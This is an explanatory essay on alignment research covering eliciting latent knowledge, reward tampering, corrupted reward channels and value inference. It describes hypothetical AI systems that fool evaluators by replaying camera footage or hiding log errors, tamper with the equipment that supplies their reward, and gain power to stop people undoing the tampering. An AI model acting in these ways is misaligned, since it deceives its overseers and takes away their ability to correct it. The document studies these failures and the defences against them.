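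| Plan | Predictor's probability that the diamond is safe | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel shutter | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Old recording | 3% | 3% | 99% |

The search selects the shutter when it uses the direct translator and the recording when it uses the human simulator, in which case the owner almost certainly loses the diamond.

A better honest plan wouldn't change this result unless it never failed. If a plan leaves the camera alone and keeps the diamond safe with probability p, the human simulator's average answer is 0.99p, which is less than 0.99 whenever p is below 1. The honest plan is at a disadvantage because its failures are visible, while the recording hides any failure. An imperfect grasp had the same disadvantage against the hovering robot hand.

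Even if deceptive plans are rare, a planner that ranks plans by the human simulator's answers will find them. If 10 plans in 100,000 fool the camera completely and every other plan has some risk of visible failure, a search through all 100,000 will end on one of the 10. In the parcel example, by contrast, the system encountered empty cartons only as often as they happened to turn up.

This can happen even if no component has deception as a goal. The owner gains nothing from the reporter, because its answers only repeat what she would have concluded from the video.

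### The builder and the breaker

The argument so far is one round of the builder–breaker game. The builder proposed training the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently. The breaker described a case where this might fail because the predictor and the person use different Bayes nets. In that case, the builder hoped to get a direct translator, but the breaker pointed out that training could produce a human simulator instead.

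The builder may then challenge the story by asking for details and looking for a contradiction. If she finds one, the breaker needs a new story; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. In later rounds, the builder tries richer labels and penalties on complicated or slow reporters, and the breaker finds a counterexample to each.

The Alignment Research Center also invited the public to play as builders, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies. In one round it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid 8 of them a total of $70,000.

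The breaker's stories don't have to be likely. Christiano explained this way of working in his post *My research methodology* (2021). When a reader asked how compelling a failure story has to be, he replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar.

Some stories still do not meet this standard. In one from the post, an AI system predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. Christiano found that this story was contradictory, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulates. But he concluded that the same difficulty arises in a more modest story, where the system reasons with concepts that are merely lower-level than human ones, or that are simpler but alien.

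Christiano and colleagues also rule out some rivals from the start, such as a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They expect ordinary ways of favouring simpler functions to eliminate such a reporter. The same goes for the policy in the previous section that starts answering falsely in 2040.

The authors let one plausible failure decide a round partly because they fear that a method might break down soon after AI systems reach the human level. Another reason is that it is usually easier to think of one way for an algorithm to fail than to work out how it will behave in practice, so a researcher can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Christiano adds that if a method survives a very wide range of failure stories, it has a good chance of working even if nobody can foresee what future AI will look like.

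Christiano compares this with theoretical computer science, where a researcher who wants to guarantee an algorithm's running time looks for a graph on which the algorithm is slow. One such graph refutes the guarantee, even if it rarely comes up. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, because a theorist can specify a graph completely and nobody can do that for a story about the world. But he points out that cryptographers also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at precise definitions.

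### When the model counts as knowing

As explained in the previous section, a wrong answer counts as a win for the breaker only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. A predictor that can forecast what people will say about diamonds easily meets the first condition.

Requiring the answer to be plainly wrong keeps disputes over words out of the game. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake is clearly a robbery, but it is less clear what to call replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years. The authors also consider a model that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and a person who asks it whether this is the same chair she sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the model should answer yes, even though "chair" isn't among its own concepts. If someone has secretly replaced the chair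 with a lookalike, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The authors care mostly about such explanations of why things look normal.

Knowledge is the hardest condition to define. An appendix to the report lists signs that a model knows a fact. The fact should have effects that people can observe and roughly understand, and some feature of the model's calculations should reliably track it. This tracking should be part of why the model's forecasts are good in general. It should also help in the specific case, so that the forecast does better in the real world than it would if the model's stated answer were true.

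That last sign separates two questions the owner might ask about the recording plan. If she asks whether the camera is showing what is really happening, the human simulator assigns about 99% probability to yes. If yes were correct, the camera would probably have shown an empty pedestal, and the forecast of a diamond would have been wrong. The forecast was right because the predictor accounted for the recording, so this is a strong case of a model having information that contradicts its answer.

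The case is weaker if she asks whether the diamond is safe, because the recording shows a diamond either way and the forecast of this footage would have been just as good without the theft. The evidence that the predictor knows about the theft then has to come from other scenes, where its forecasts depend on the diamond's location. The authors don't treat their signs as necessary conditions, so this second question may count as well. But the first question is the safer test, and they say a truthful answer to it would be enough for the evaluators to avoid plans that tamper with the camera.

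### Three objections

The authors acknowledge that real neural networks are not Bayes nets, but they argue that a counterexample only has to be possible, and that a network could plausibly use this kind of inference for at least some parts of the world some of the time. They would also find it strange if a training method worked on messy networks but failed on a tidy one. Messiness might change the scale at which the problem appears. As a caricature, they suggest that a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might work for messy networks with up to a trillion. In *My research methodology*, Christiano similarly writes that a bigger and messier model is more likely to have some part with a given desirable property, but less likely to have that property in every part.

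The Bayes net also makes the direct translator easier to define, but it hardly changes the human simulator. The direct translator needs something inside the network that corresponds to diamonds and cameras, which the Bayes net provides. The human simulator needs a predicted video and a model of how people judge videos, and a capable network could have both whatever its design. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, names the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. The mapping is hardest under an *ontology mismatch*, where the AI's model represents the world with different concepts from those humans use.

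Another objection is that the problem rests on the word "knows", which has no formal definition. The authors concede this and don't expect to have a definition until the problem is solved. They argue that they can do without one for now, because every strategy proposed so far fails in some case where there is little doubt that the model knew the answer. They would count a strategy whose only apparent failures were debatable as major progress.

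This works for the breaker, who can choose the clearest case. It helps less when someone studying a real network has to decide whether it gave a wrong answer despite having the right information or because it lacked that information. The authors acknowledge that they can't test their signs of knowledge in an arbitrary situation. The decoder that Pan and colleagues trained has the same problem. If it gives a wrong answer about another model's activations, the decoder may be at fault, or the other model may not have had the information.

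One can also accept the whole argument and still doubt that it has much bearing on the systems people are likely to build. The authors give no estimate of how likely the human simulator is. They consider it plausible that advanced models will represent the world mostly in familiar terms, and they can't say whether matching a model's concepts to human ones is 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. In *My research methodology*, Christiano gave a chance of perhaps 50% that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. The authors argue that experimenters can use failure stories to decide what to measure, and that strategies worked out in advance will be ready if simpler ones fail.

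To estimate the chance of getting a human simulator, a developer would need evidence of how real models answer when people can't check them. Such evidence is hard to collect. In a 2026 post on automating alignment research, Anthropic lists eliciting a model's latent knowledge as a hard-to-supervise task, in contrast to failures such as deception, which have public benchmarks.

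## Reinforcement learning: the goal and the reward signal as rival explanations

The SmartVault's reporter can describe the camera but cannot tamper with it, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can sometimes change the output of the equipment that produces its reward. The agent can also run experiments on that equipment. In question answering, error-free training data fit the intended policy and the feedback-modelling policy equally well. An agent that can experiment may generate data that distinguish the two and favour the feedback-modelling policy.

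### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue for this with an imaginary box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. Assuming that such a box exists sets aside the problem of measuring how good the world is. The designers still have to get the number into a computer, so they point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

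In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses about this reward and names them for their distance from the agent's own computation.

- The *distal* model is that reward equals the number on the box.
- The *proximal* model is that reward equals the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the distal and proximal models both fit every reward the agent has received. An agent that acts on the distal model follows the intended policy, and one that acts on the proximal model follows the feedback-modelling policy. The agreement set contains the situations where the camera has a clear view of the box.

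The agent can test the two models by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.3 and the sheet has 1.0 written on it. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.3 and the proximal model a reward of 1.0. The agent receives 1.0, because the program reads whatever digits are in the image. This result would nearly rule out the distal model even if the agent had given it a probability of 99%. No version of the test would favor the distal model, because changing the number on the box behind the sheet doesn't change the reward. According to the paper's abstract, the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". People send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward is what satisfied them.

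Taping a "1" in front of the camera is still a poor plan, because people would notice. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left and would earn 600 by honest work, at 0.6 per step. If it tapes over the camera and people switch it off ten steps later, it earns 10. One of the podcast's hosts asked why the agent wouldn't overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward, and Cohen gave the same answer. Tampering earns more reward only if the agent can prevent anyone from undoing it, so the agent has a reason to gain power first. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had already described this incentive. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably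 be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The other host suspected that the argument depends only on the agent's incentive to avoid being switched off, and that the two models are a distraction. Cohen replied that an agent that believed the distal model might seek power too, but it would use that power to raise the number on the box, which by assumption means making the world better. If the reward came from a person's report of her own satisfaction, such an agent would also have to consider that a takeover would dissatisfy her.

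### Six assumptions

Cohen's conclusion depends on six assumptions, and he volunteers exceptions to several of them himself.

1. **The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.** Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out within a few runs what earns points. He grants that an agent could do some narrow tasks without any such reasoning. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that better performance requires a more accurate model. This supports part of the assumption. An agent with a good model of cameras could still have a goal that has nothing to do with them, and some critics deny that trained agents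 need pursue reward at all.

2. **The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.** Cohen says he has deliberately designed an agent for which this fails. He also describes a pessimistic learner, which keeps many models that fit its past and judges each plan by the worst of them. A radically new plan then looks bad under at least one model, so the agent avoids it. He doubts that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would produce an exception by accident.

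3. **The agent does not find the distal model far more plausible from the start.** A chess program probably violates this assumption. "Winning earns reward" is much simpler than a story about a computer on planet Earth that simulates a chess game and could be interfered with. One host suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the proximal model can absorb this by becoming "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button that cancels it". The extra clause does make the proximal model more complicated, and he would like to see someone find out whether enough such clauses could make an agent disregard it.

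4. **The test is cheap.** Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find cheap experiments, but an agent that cares only about its next few rewards may not be able to afford even those.

5. **Some course of action open to the agent would give it secure control over its reward.** Designers could try to rule this out with a sealed room. The agent shares the room with a human operator, communicates only through text on a screen, and counts only rewards received before the door opens. Cohen thinks such a room could probably be made secure. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it would gain nothing from what she did after leaving.

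6. **An advanced agent beats a weaker opponent whenever winning is possible.** The hosts objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and that other capable AI systems could stand guard. Cohen agreed that a takeover is very hard. He doubted the guards, because an intruder could offer them maximal reward forever and they would have no reason to refuse. But this reply assumes that the guards themselves satisfy most of the assumptions above. A guard that cares only about the next hour has little use for the offer.

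Several of these assumptions trade off against each other. In an invented example, honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, and testing the camera takes up one step of work. The agent gives the proximal model a 1% chance of being right. If it is right, and the agent can secure the camera, the reward rises to 1.0 per step from then on. The expected gain from testing is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for every remaining step, so the test is worthwhile if more than 150 steps remain, but not if only five do. If the agent instead puts the chance at one in a billion, as a chess program might, the test is worthwhile only if more than 1.5 billion steps remain.

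The argument therefore applies much less to narrow or short-sighted designs than to others. Cohen presents it as a way to move uncertainty about the future into assumptions that people can examine. He thinks it is plausible, but unlikely, that agents advanced enough to satisfy those assumptions are 80 years away.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers agents that, instead of covering the camera, alter the program that computes their reward or the human feedback that program learns from.

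### When the observed reward may be wrong

A natural fix is to build an agent that treats its reward as evidence about the goal instead of as the goal itself. If such an agent found that a sheet of paper changed the reward, it could conclude that the reading was false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already examined how well this approach works in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017).

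In their model, each state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. A *corruption function* maps the true reward to the observed reward, and the agent sees only the observed one. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads 1 there regardless of the true reward. They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an agent that knows all the facts.

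Their first theorem is a *no-free-lunch* result, meaning that no method does well without assumptions about the problem. If the true reward and the corruption could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

Suppose the robot spends 100 steps in a house with two rooms, and observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. These readings are correct in one possible world and reversed in another, where the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0. The robot observes the same thing in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it spends x steps in the shower, its true reward is x in the first world and 100 − x in the second. The highest possible true reward is 100 in each world, so its regret is 100 − x in the first and x in the second. The larger of these is at least 50. The worst policy has a regret of 100. The general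 proof uses the same reversal.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because if anything can be corrupt then the observed reward carries no information. They then make the problem much easier by assuming that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and that high rewards are common. They compare an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that maximises the expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. For any q above 1, there are still problems of this kind in which both agents do almost as badly as possible. With n states that nobody has certified as safe, their average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n.

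Suppose ten such states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the agent settles on the state that shows 1.0. The same readings would occur if that state were really worth 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 were worth 1.0. Only two of the ten readings would be wrong, but the agent would get 0.9 less than it could at every step. Treating reward as evidence doesn't help here, because nothing in the evidence indicates which readings to distrust.

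According to Everitt and colleagues, the difficulty arises because an ordinary agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward reading in the shower is false, no observation from another state can contradict it. They propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how valuable showering is.

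Their smallest example has two states, A and B, and at most one is corrupt. A corrupt state can falsify only the feedback the agent receives while in that state.

| Feedback | Heard in A | Heard in B | True rewards of A and B that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the current state only | A is worth 0 | B is worth 1 | 0 and 0; 0 and 1; 1 and 1 |
| About both states | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

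With feedback about both states, any answer other than "0 and 1" would require both states to be corrupt, and the agent knows that at most one is. The general theorem is that an agent able to move between all the states can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can get feedback about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With one corrupt state (q = 1), three sources are enough, because the two correct reports form a majority. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then shrinks towards zero.

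Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations, given when the agent is back in a safe laboratory, could meet this condition. They think stories about human values, which an agent might encounter almost anywhere, could also meet it.

But the theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, which is reasonable for a faulty sensor but much less so for a mistaken person. The judge in the parcel example mistakes an empty carton for the parcel wherever the agent asks her. Her reports are all wrong in the same way, so a majority vote confirms the error. Everitt and colleagues note that without their assumptions, an agent can't tell a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. They suggest that misjudgements by supervisors need different assumptions.

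They also consider a *quantilising* agent, which picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above some threshold instead of going to the best one. Suppose 1 of 1,000 states is corrupt and high rewards are common. At the threshold they recommend, about 0.97, at least 31 states qualify, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most about one time in 31. Its average regret is at most about 0.06, while the other two agents' regret could be close to 1. This protection depends on corrupt states being rare among those with high observed reward, so it fails if a grader makes the same mistake on a large share of them.

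### Values and errors

A person's actions can also provide evidence about her goals. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm observes what someone does and looks for the reward function that would explain it. This requires an assumption about how competently she pursues her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an algorithm could infer without any such assumption.

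They describe a person with a reward function, which scores her options, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her good sense, biases and mistakes. They also assume the algorithm knows exactly what she does in every situation, so it can learn nothing more by watching her. Their first theorem is that every reward function remains possible, because for each one, some planner produces exactly her behaviour.

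Suppose a woman chooses cake over soup at lunch 100 days in a row. She may value cake at 1 and soup at 0 and choose accordingly. She may value soup at 1 and cake at 0 but lack the willpower to resist cake. She may systematically choose what she values least, or value neither and take cake by reflex. If an assistant adopts the first explanation when the second is true, and serves her cake for another 100 days, she loses 100 units of value. Watching her in other restaurants doesn't rule out any of these explanations, because each can include a planner that fits her choices there too.

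Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as people do when they continue 2, 4, 8 with 16, isn't enough to infer a person's values from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct account of the woman's values and biases takes a program of a million bits. Adding a minus sign in front of her reward function, and another inside the planner to cancel it, makes the program perhaps 50 bits longer. The new program is almost as simple and predicts exactly the same behaviour, but it reverses all her values.

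Some empty explanations are simpler still. In one, she has no preferences, and her behaviour is written into her planner. In another, she values doing exactly whatever she does. Both need little more than a description of her behaviour, which is information that every explanation that fits must contain anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these explanations are among the simplest available.

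Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the correct account is much more complicated. Their evidence is that human biases are full of odd detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include facts like these. The proofs depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct account is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the results to languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they define.

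Under the earlier definition, an algorithm can have learned the rater's rule h completely and still be unable to recover the intended answers f, so predicting raters more accurately cannot solve the problem.

However, people infer each other's values every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake) that they didn't get from observation alone. Designers could still try to build such assumptions into an algorithm, but the theorem means that somebody has to supply them.

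### What the rater cannot see

In the cake example, the algorithm saw everything the woman did. In the paper by Lang and colleagues, the rater's way of judging is known, but she sees only part of what the agent does. Training favours the policy with the highest average G-obs, her estimate of its worth. The paper names two ways such a policy can go wrong.

*Overestimation* is the amount by which the rater values behaviour above its true worth, averaged over a policy's behaviour and counted as zero where she doesn't overvalue it. *Underestimation* is the corresponding average for behaviour she values below its true worth. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to the rater and increases her overestimation. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces her underestimation but has lower true worth, as when an employee spends the afternoon documenting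 the morning's work instead of doing more.

The theorem is that if training settles on a policy that is worth less than the best policy but looks better to the rater, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy. A rater's estimate equals the true worth plus her overestimation minus her underestimation, so if the estimate rises while the worth falls, overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both.

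The software assistant from the first section can illustrate both failures. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues treat the rater's suspicion as a parameter, the probability she assigns to a clean log hiding an error. In the following invented example, this probability is 20%, an installation succeeds 60% of the time, and success is worth 1. The assistant can leave its log alone, hide any errors, or print a long report that proves what happened but takes up 0.05 worth of the user's time.

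| Policy | True worth | Rater's estimate | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the log alone | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Hide errors | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Print a long report | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving the log alone is as useful to the user as hiding errors, and it doesn't mislead her. But it gets the lowest estimate of the three policies, because she doubts even the honest successes. Hiding errors gets the highest estimate, through deceptive inflation. If a more suspicious rater thinks a clean log hides an error half the time, her estimate for hiding errors is only 0.50. The long report then wins with 0.55, so the winning policy wastes effort (overjustification) instead of deceiving her, and leaving the log alone still loses.

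### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Everitt and colleagues separated the state the agent is in from the state it receives feedback about. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies the same idea to actions. In ordinary approval training, a rater scores the action the agent is taking, and the agent learns to prefer actions with high scores. If an action inflates its own score by interfering with the scoring, the agent learns to prefer that action. In *decoupled approval*, the agent picks a second action, the *query*, separately from the one it takes. The rater scores the query, and training uses that score to adjust how often the agent chooses the queried action.

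Suppose an agent can either work or tamper with its feedback. A rater would score working 0.6 and tampering 0, but whenever the agent tampers, every score arrives as 1. The agent chooses each action half the time. Under ordinary approval, working gets 0.6 and tampering gets 1, so the agent learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, the rater scores an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes, so the agent is tampering during half the queries about each action. Queries about working return 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 on average, and queries about tampering return 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Tampering still inflates scores, but it does so equally often for both actions, so working keeps the higher average and the agent learns to work.

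If the agent tampers on a share t of its steps, the advantage of working is 0.6 × (1 − t). This advantage shrinks as tampering becomes more common and reaches zero when the agent always tampers, so that agent gets no signal to stop.

The paper isolates the effect of the separate query by comparing decoupled agents with approval agents that differ only in always asking about the action they are taking. Both kinds are short-sighted, so short-sightedness alone can't explain a difference between them. Another comparison uses standard reinforcement learning with a penalty from a neural network trained to detect tampering. That detector needs labelled examples, so someone has to recognise tampering before the agent can learn to avoid it.

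Decoupling fails if the interference depends on the query. Suppose tampering changes the scores to 1 for tampering and 0 for working. Working then averages 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, while tampering still averages 0.5, so the agent learns to tamper. An action that alters the rater's opinions, rather than jamming the equipment, could easily have this kind of selective effect.

A separate query also doesn't correct an honest mistake. If the hovering robot hand fools a rater, she will still approve of hovering when a query asks about it. Answering queries is also harder than scoring results, because she must judge an action from its description before she can see what it leads to.

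*MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", addresses tampering that takes several steps to set up. One of its test cases, Camera Dropbox, is similar to the box and camera example. An agent on a grid has two blocks and must push one into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 at every step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block entering the hole. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, the episode doesn't end and the agent can collect a second reward. Suppose pushing one block in takes 10 steps, while blocking the camera and then pushing both in takes 25. The first plan earns 0.90 and the second 1.75, so an agent that plans ahead blocks the camera.

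Under MONA's method, the agent optimises each step separately, using an overseer's approval to judge which steps are promising for the longer term. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, so the agent learns to do it only if the overseer approves. The method weakens the long-horizon assumption that Cohen's argument depends on, but the agent now has to rely on the overseer's foresight. If she doesn't realise what a block in front of the camera is for, she may approve pushing it there.

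## Which of the two policies training is likely to find

When the intended policy and the feedback-modelling policy both fit every label, the training method's inductive bias determines which one training finds. Nobody can yet calculate that bias for a large network, so researchers argue about which policy would be easier to learn. Most of their arguments concern the SmartVault's two reporters: the direct translator, which puts the predictor's information into human terms, and the human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video.

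"Easier" can mean that a policy takes less information to specify or less computation to run. Developers can strengthen either preference by adding a penalty to the loss. In Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode, training minimises the question-answering loss plus 0.1 times a penalty. The penalty for complexity is the sum of the reporter's squared parameters, and the penalty for slowness is the reporter's running time. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters fit them equally well, so training favours the one with the lower penalty.

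### Reusing a model of people

Christiano's main worry in 2021 was that the reporter could become a human simulator by reusing part of the predictor. A system that predicts a world with people in it already has to predict what they do, including how they answer questions, so the reporter only has to find that part of the predictor and read off the answer. To become a direct translator, it has to learn rules that connect the predictor's concepts to words such as "diamond" and "stolen". It has to learn them from scratch because forecasting video never required them.

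To use invented numbers, suppose specifying the translation rules takes 5,000 bits and locating the predictor's model of people takes 500, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Both reporters use the same predictor, so its size cancels out. The human simulator is then 4,500 bits simpler, even if every label is correct.

How much the simulator saves depends on what the system already models. A predictor for an empty shelf is unlikely to model people, and one that forecasts how thieves move may not model how a rater answers questions. A language model is the worst case, because its training data includes an enormous amount of text in which people answer questions.

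But that text may also supply most of the translation. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that current models need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in training. It argues that this makes them more likely to structure a model's motivations, but grants that a model can understand a concept without caring about it. If a language model already has a concept of what is true, as distinct from what people believe, the honest policy may also need only a short pointer to that concept.

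Christiano and colleagues doubt that stopping the reporter from using the predictor's model of people would help much, because the reporter could learn its own model from the labels, and that might still be simpler than translation. They therefore concentrate on a simulator that builds its model from scratch. They also advise against letting the reporter share the predictor's parameters just to learn from fewer examples, because sharing could favour imitation.

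### Complexity

If the human simulator can't reuse parts of the predictor, it seems complex. It has to contain the person's whole model of the world, with all its variables and their relationships, and a procedure for inference. The direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator.

Developers could increase this advantage by training a reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as which locations contain diamonds. A translator for that question needs only a few concepts, while a simulator still needs nearly the whole human model, because almost anything in the video might affect what a person would conclude about the diamonds. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because developers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

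The counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the translation may keep getting longer, while the human model stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator has to recognise people among the bodies. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translator has to bridge more layers at each step. They admit that this example isn't very realistic and that the growth can't go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

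Their Game of Life example shows how the descriptions of the two policies grow as objects get larger. To recognise a "D", the translator needs its exact pattern of live cells. If the pattern fits in a 3-by-3 box, writing it down takes at most 9 bits. Now suppose every object is made of far more cells, and people's observations are correspondingly coarser, so that a D looks the same to them as before. A pattern in a 3,000-by-3,000 box can take up to 9 million bits, but the person's description of a D has barely changed. In general, the translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells and the human model's grows more slowly, so for large enough objects the simulator is simpler.

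The same penalty can therefore favour honesty in a small system and simulation in a large one, and a developer who tested it only on small systems would get no warning. Whether this switch happens depends on how large networks represent the world. If they use familiar concepts, the translation would stay short, but Christiano and colleagues think language models may process some information in alien ways that have no short explanation.

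### Speed

A penalty on computation seems to favour the translator for a different reason. The human simulator has to compute what a person would infer from the video, even to answer a single question, whereas the translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed.

Looking up a conclusion can be slow if it is spread across a huge predictor. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the translator needs to read one in a million of them, which takes 10 million steps. Suppose also that the simulator makes the person's inference by checking every combination of the facts she can't see directly. (Only the predictor's size comes from Christiano and colleagues.) With 15 uncertain yes-or-no facts, the simulator checks about 33,000 combinations and is about 300 times faster than the translator. With 40, it checks about a trillion, and the translator is about 100,000 times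 faster.

The outcome therefore depends on how hard it is to infer what is happening in the training scenes. The translator's advantage could grow as systems get larger, because a larger predictor does more inference that the translator can reuse. But if a person can easily understand the training scenes, the simulator only has to do easy inference.

Making the scenes harder doesn't always help. If a scene contains an encrypted message that nobody can decrypt in a reasonable time, the translator can't report the text, and neither can the simulator. Developers need scenes where the inference is hard but the predictor has made it, and where the labeller knows the answer, perhaps because she set up the scene herself.

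Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample much less conclusive than the one about complexity. They can't rule out a clever data set on which translation saves enough computation for training to favor it. They would also accept a weaker result, in which the reporter that needs the least computation isn't honest but uses honest translation as an internal step. Developers could then try to extract that step.

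### Errors in the labels

Predictable errors in the labels favour the feedback-modelling policy. One way to compare this advantage with a difference in complexity is to measure the length of a message that would convey the labels to someone who has only the scenes. The message describes a policy, then lists the labels it gets wrong. The policy with the shortest total message accounts for the data most concisely.

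As an illustration, take the parcel example, with 10,000 yes-or-no labels of which 200, or 2%, are wrong because the judge mistakes empty cartons for parcels. A perfect feedback-modelling policy reproduces the errors, so it needs no list. For the intended policy, an efficient code for the list costs, on average per label,

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.1414 bits.

That comes to about 1,414 bits for all 10,000 labels, or about 7 bits per error. This comparison therefore favours the feedback-modelling policy if its description is less than 1,414 bits longer than the intended policy's. The description lengths in the table are invented.

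| Policy | Bits to describe it | Bits to list its exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended policy | 5,000 | 1,414 | 6,414 |
| Intended policy, except that it calls empty cartons parcels | 5,100 | 0 | 5,100 |
| Feedback-modelling policy with its own model of the judge | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Feedback-modelling policy that reuses an existing model of the judge | 500 | 0 | 500 |

If the labels had no errors, the intended policy would beat the feedback-modelling policy by 1,000 bits. With 200 errors, the intended policy loses by 414 bits. But the feedback-modelling policy has to predict the judge accurately to win. If it mispredicted 50 of the judge's labels, listing those mistakes would take about 454 bits, and it would lose narrowly.

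The number of bits needed to list the exceptions grows with the number of labels, while the descriptions of the two policies stay the same length. The intended policy's 1,000-bit advantage lasts for about 7,000 labels at an error rate of 2%, and about 88,000 at 0.1%. Cleaner data delays the switch to the other policy, but more data of the same quality eventually causes it.

Two points weaken this argument: random mistakes would give neither policy an advantage, and a network could still answer honestly by memorising the 200 exceptions, which takes the 6,414 bits in the first row.

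The policy in the second row takes a shorter message to describe than memorising does. It repeats the judge's mistake about cartons but none of her others, whereas the feedback-modelling policy would repeat them all, including mistakes that never came up in training. When the errors follow one simple pattern, training may produce a policy that includes that pattern as a local exception. The feedback-modelling policy has the greatest advantage when the errors are too varied for a few exceptions to cover. Message length is also only a proxy for which policies gradient descent tends to find, and nobody knows how good a proxy it is.

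Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has treated these errors as a central obstacle. Christiano and colleagues report that he seemed tentatively optimistic about the systems of the time but expected that the best possible predictor of a user's labels would always model the user. They consider the inductive bias a more fundamental problem than the errors. If training favoured the honest reporter on perfect data, it would still favour it despite some small number of errors, and developers could work to keep errors below that number. A reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, while one that needs a billion examples might require an error rate of about one in a billion.

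They suggest several ways to reach such rates. Developers could count an answer as wrong only if a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that she doesn't penalise an honest answer for differing from what she would have written. They could train a second system to point out how she might be mistaken. And if a few examples cause training to favour imitation, they should have an unusually large influence on the reporter's answers to disputed questions, so developers could find and recheck them.

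### Whether trained systems pursue reward

These comparisons treat the policies as finished programs. Writers who ask what reinforcement learning produces disagree about whether the trained system will care about reward.

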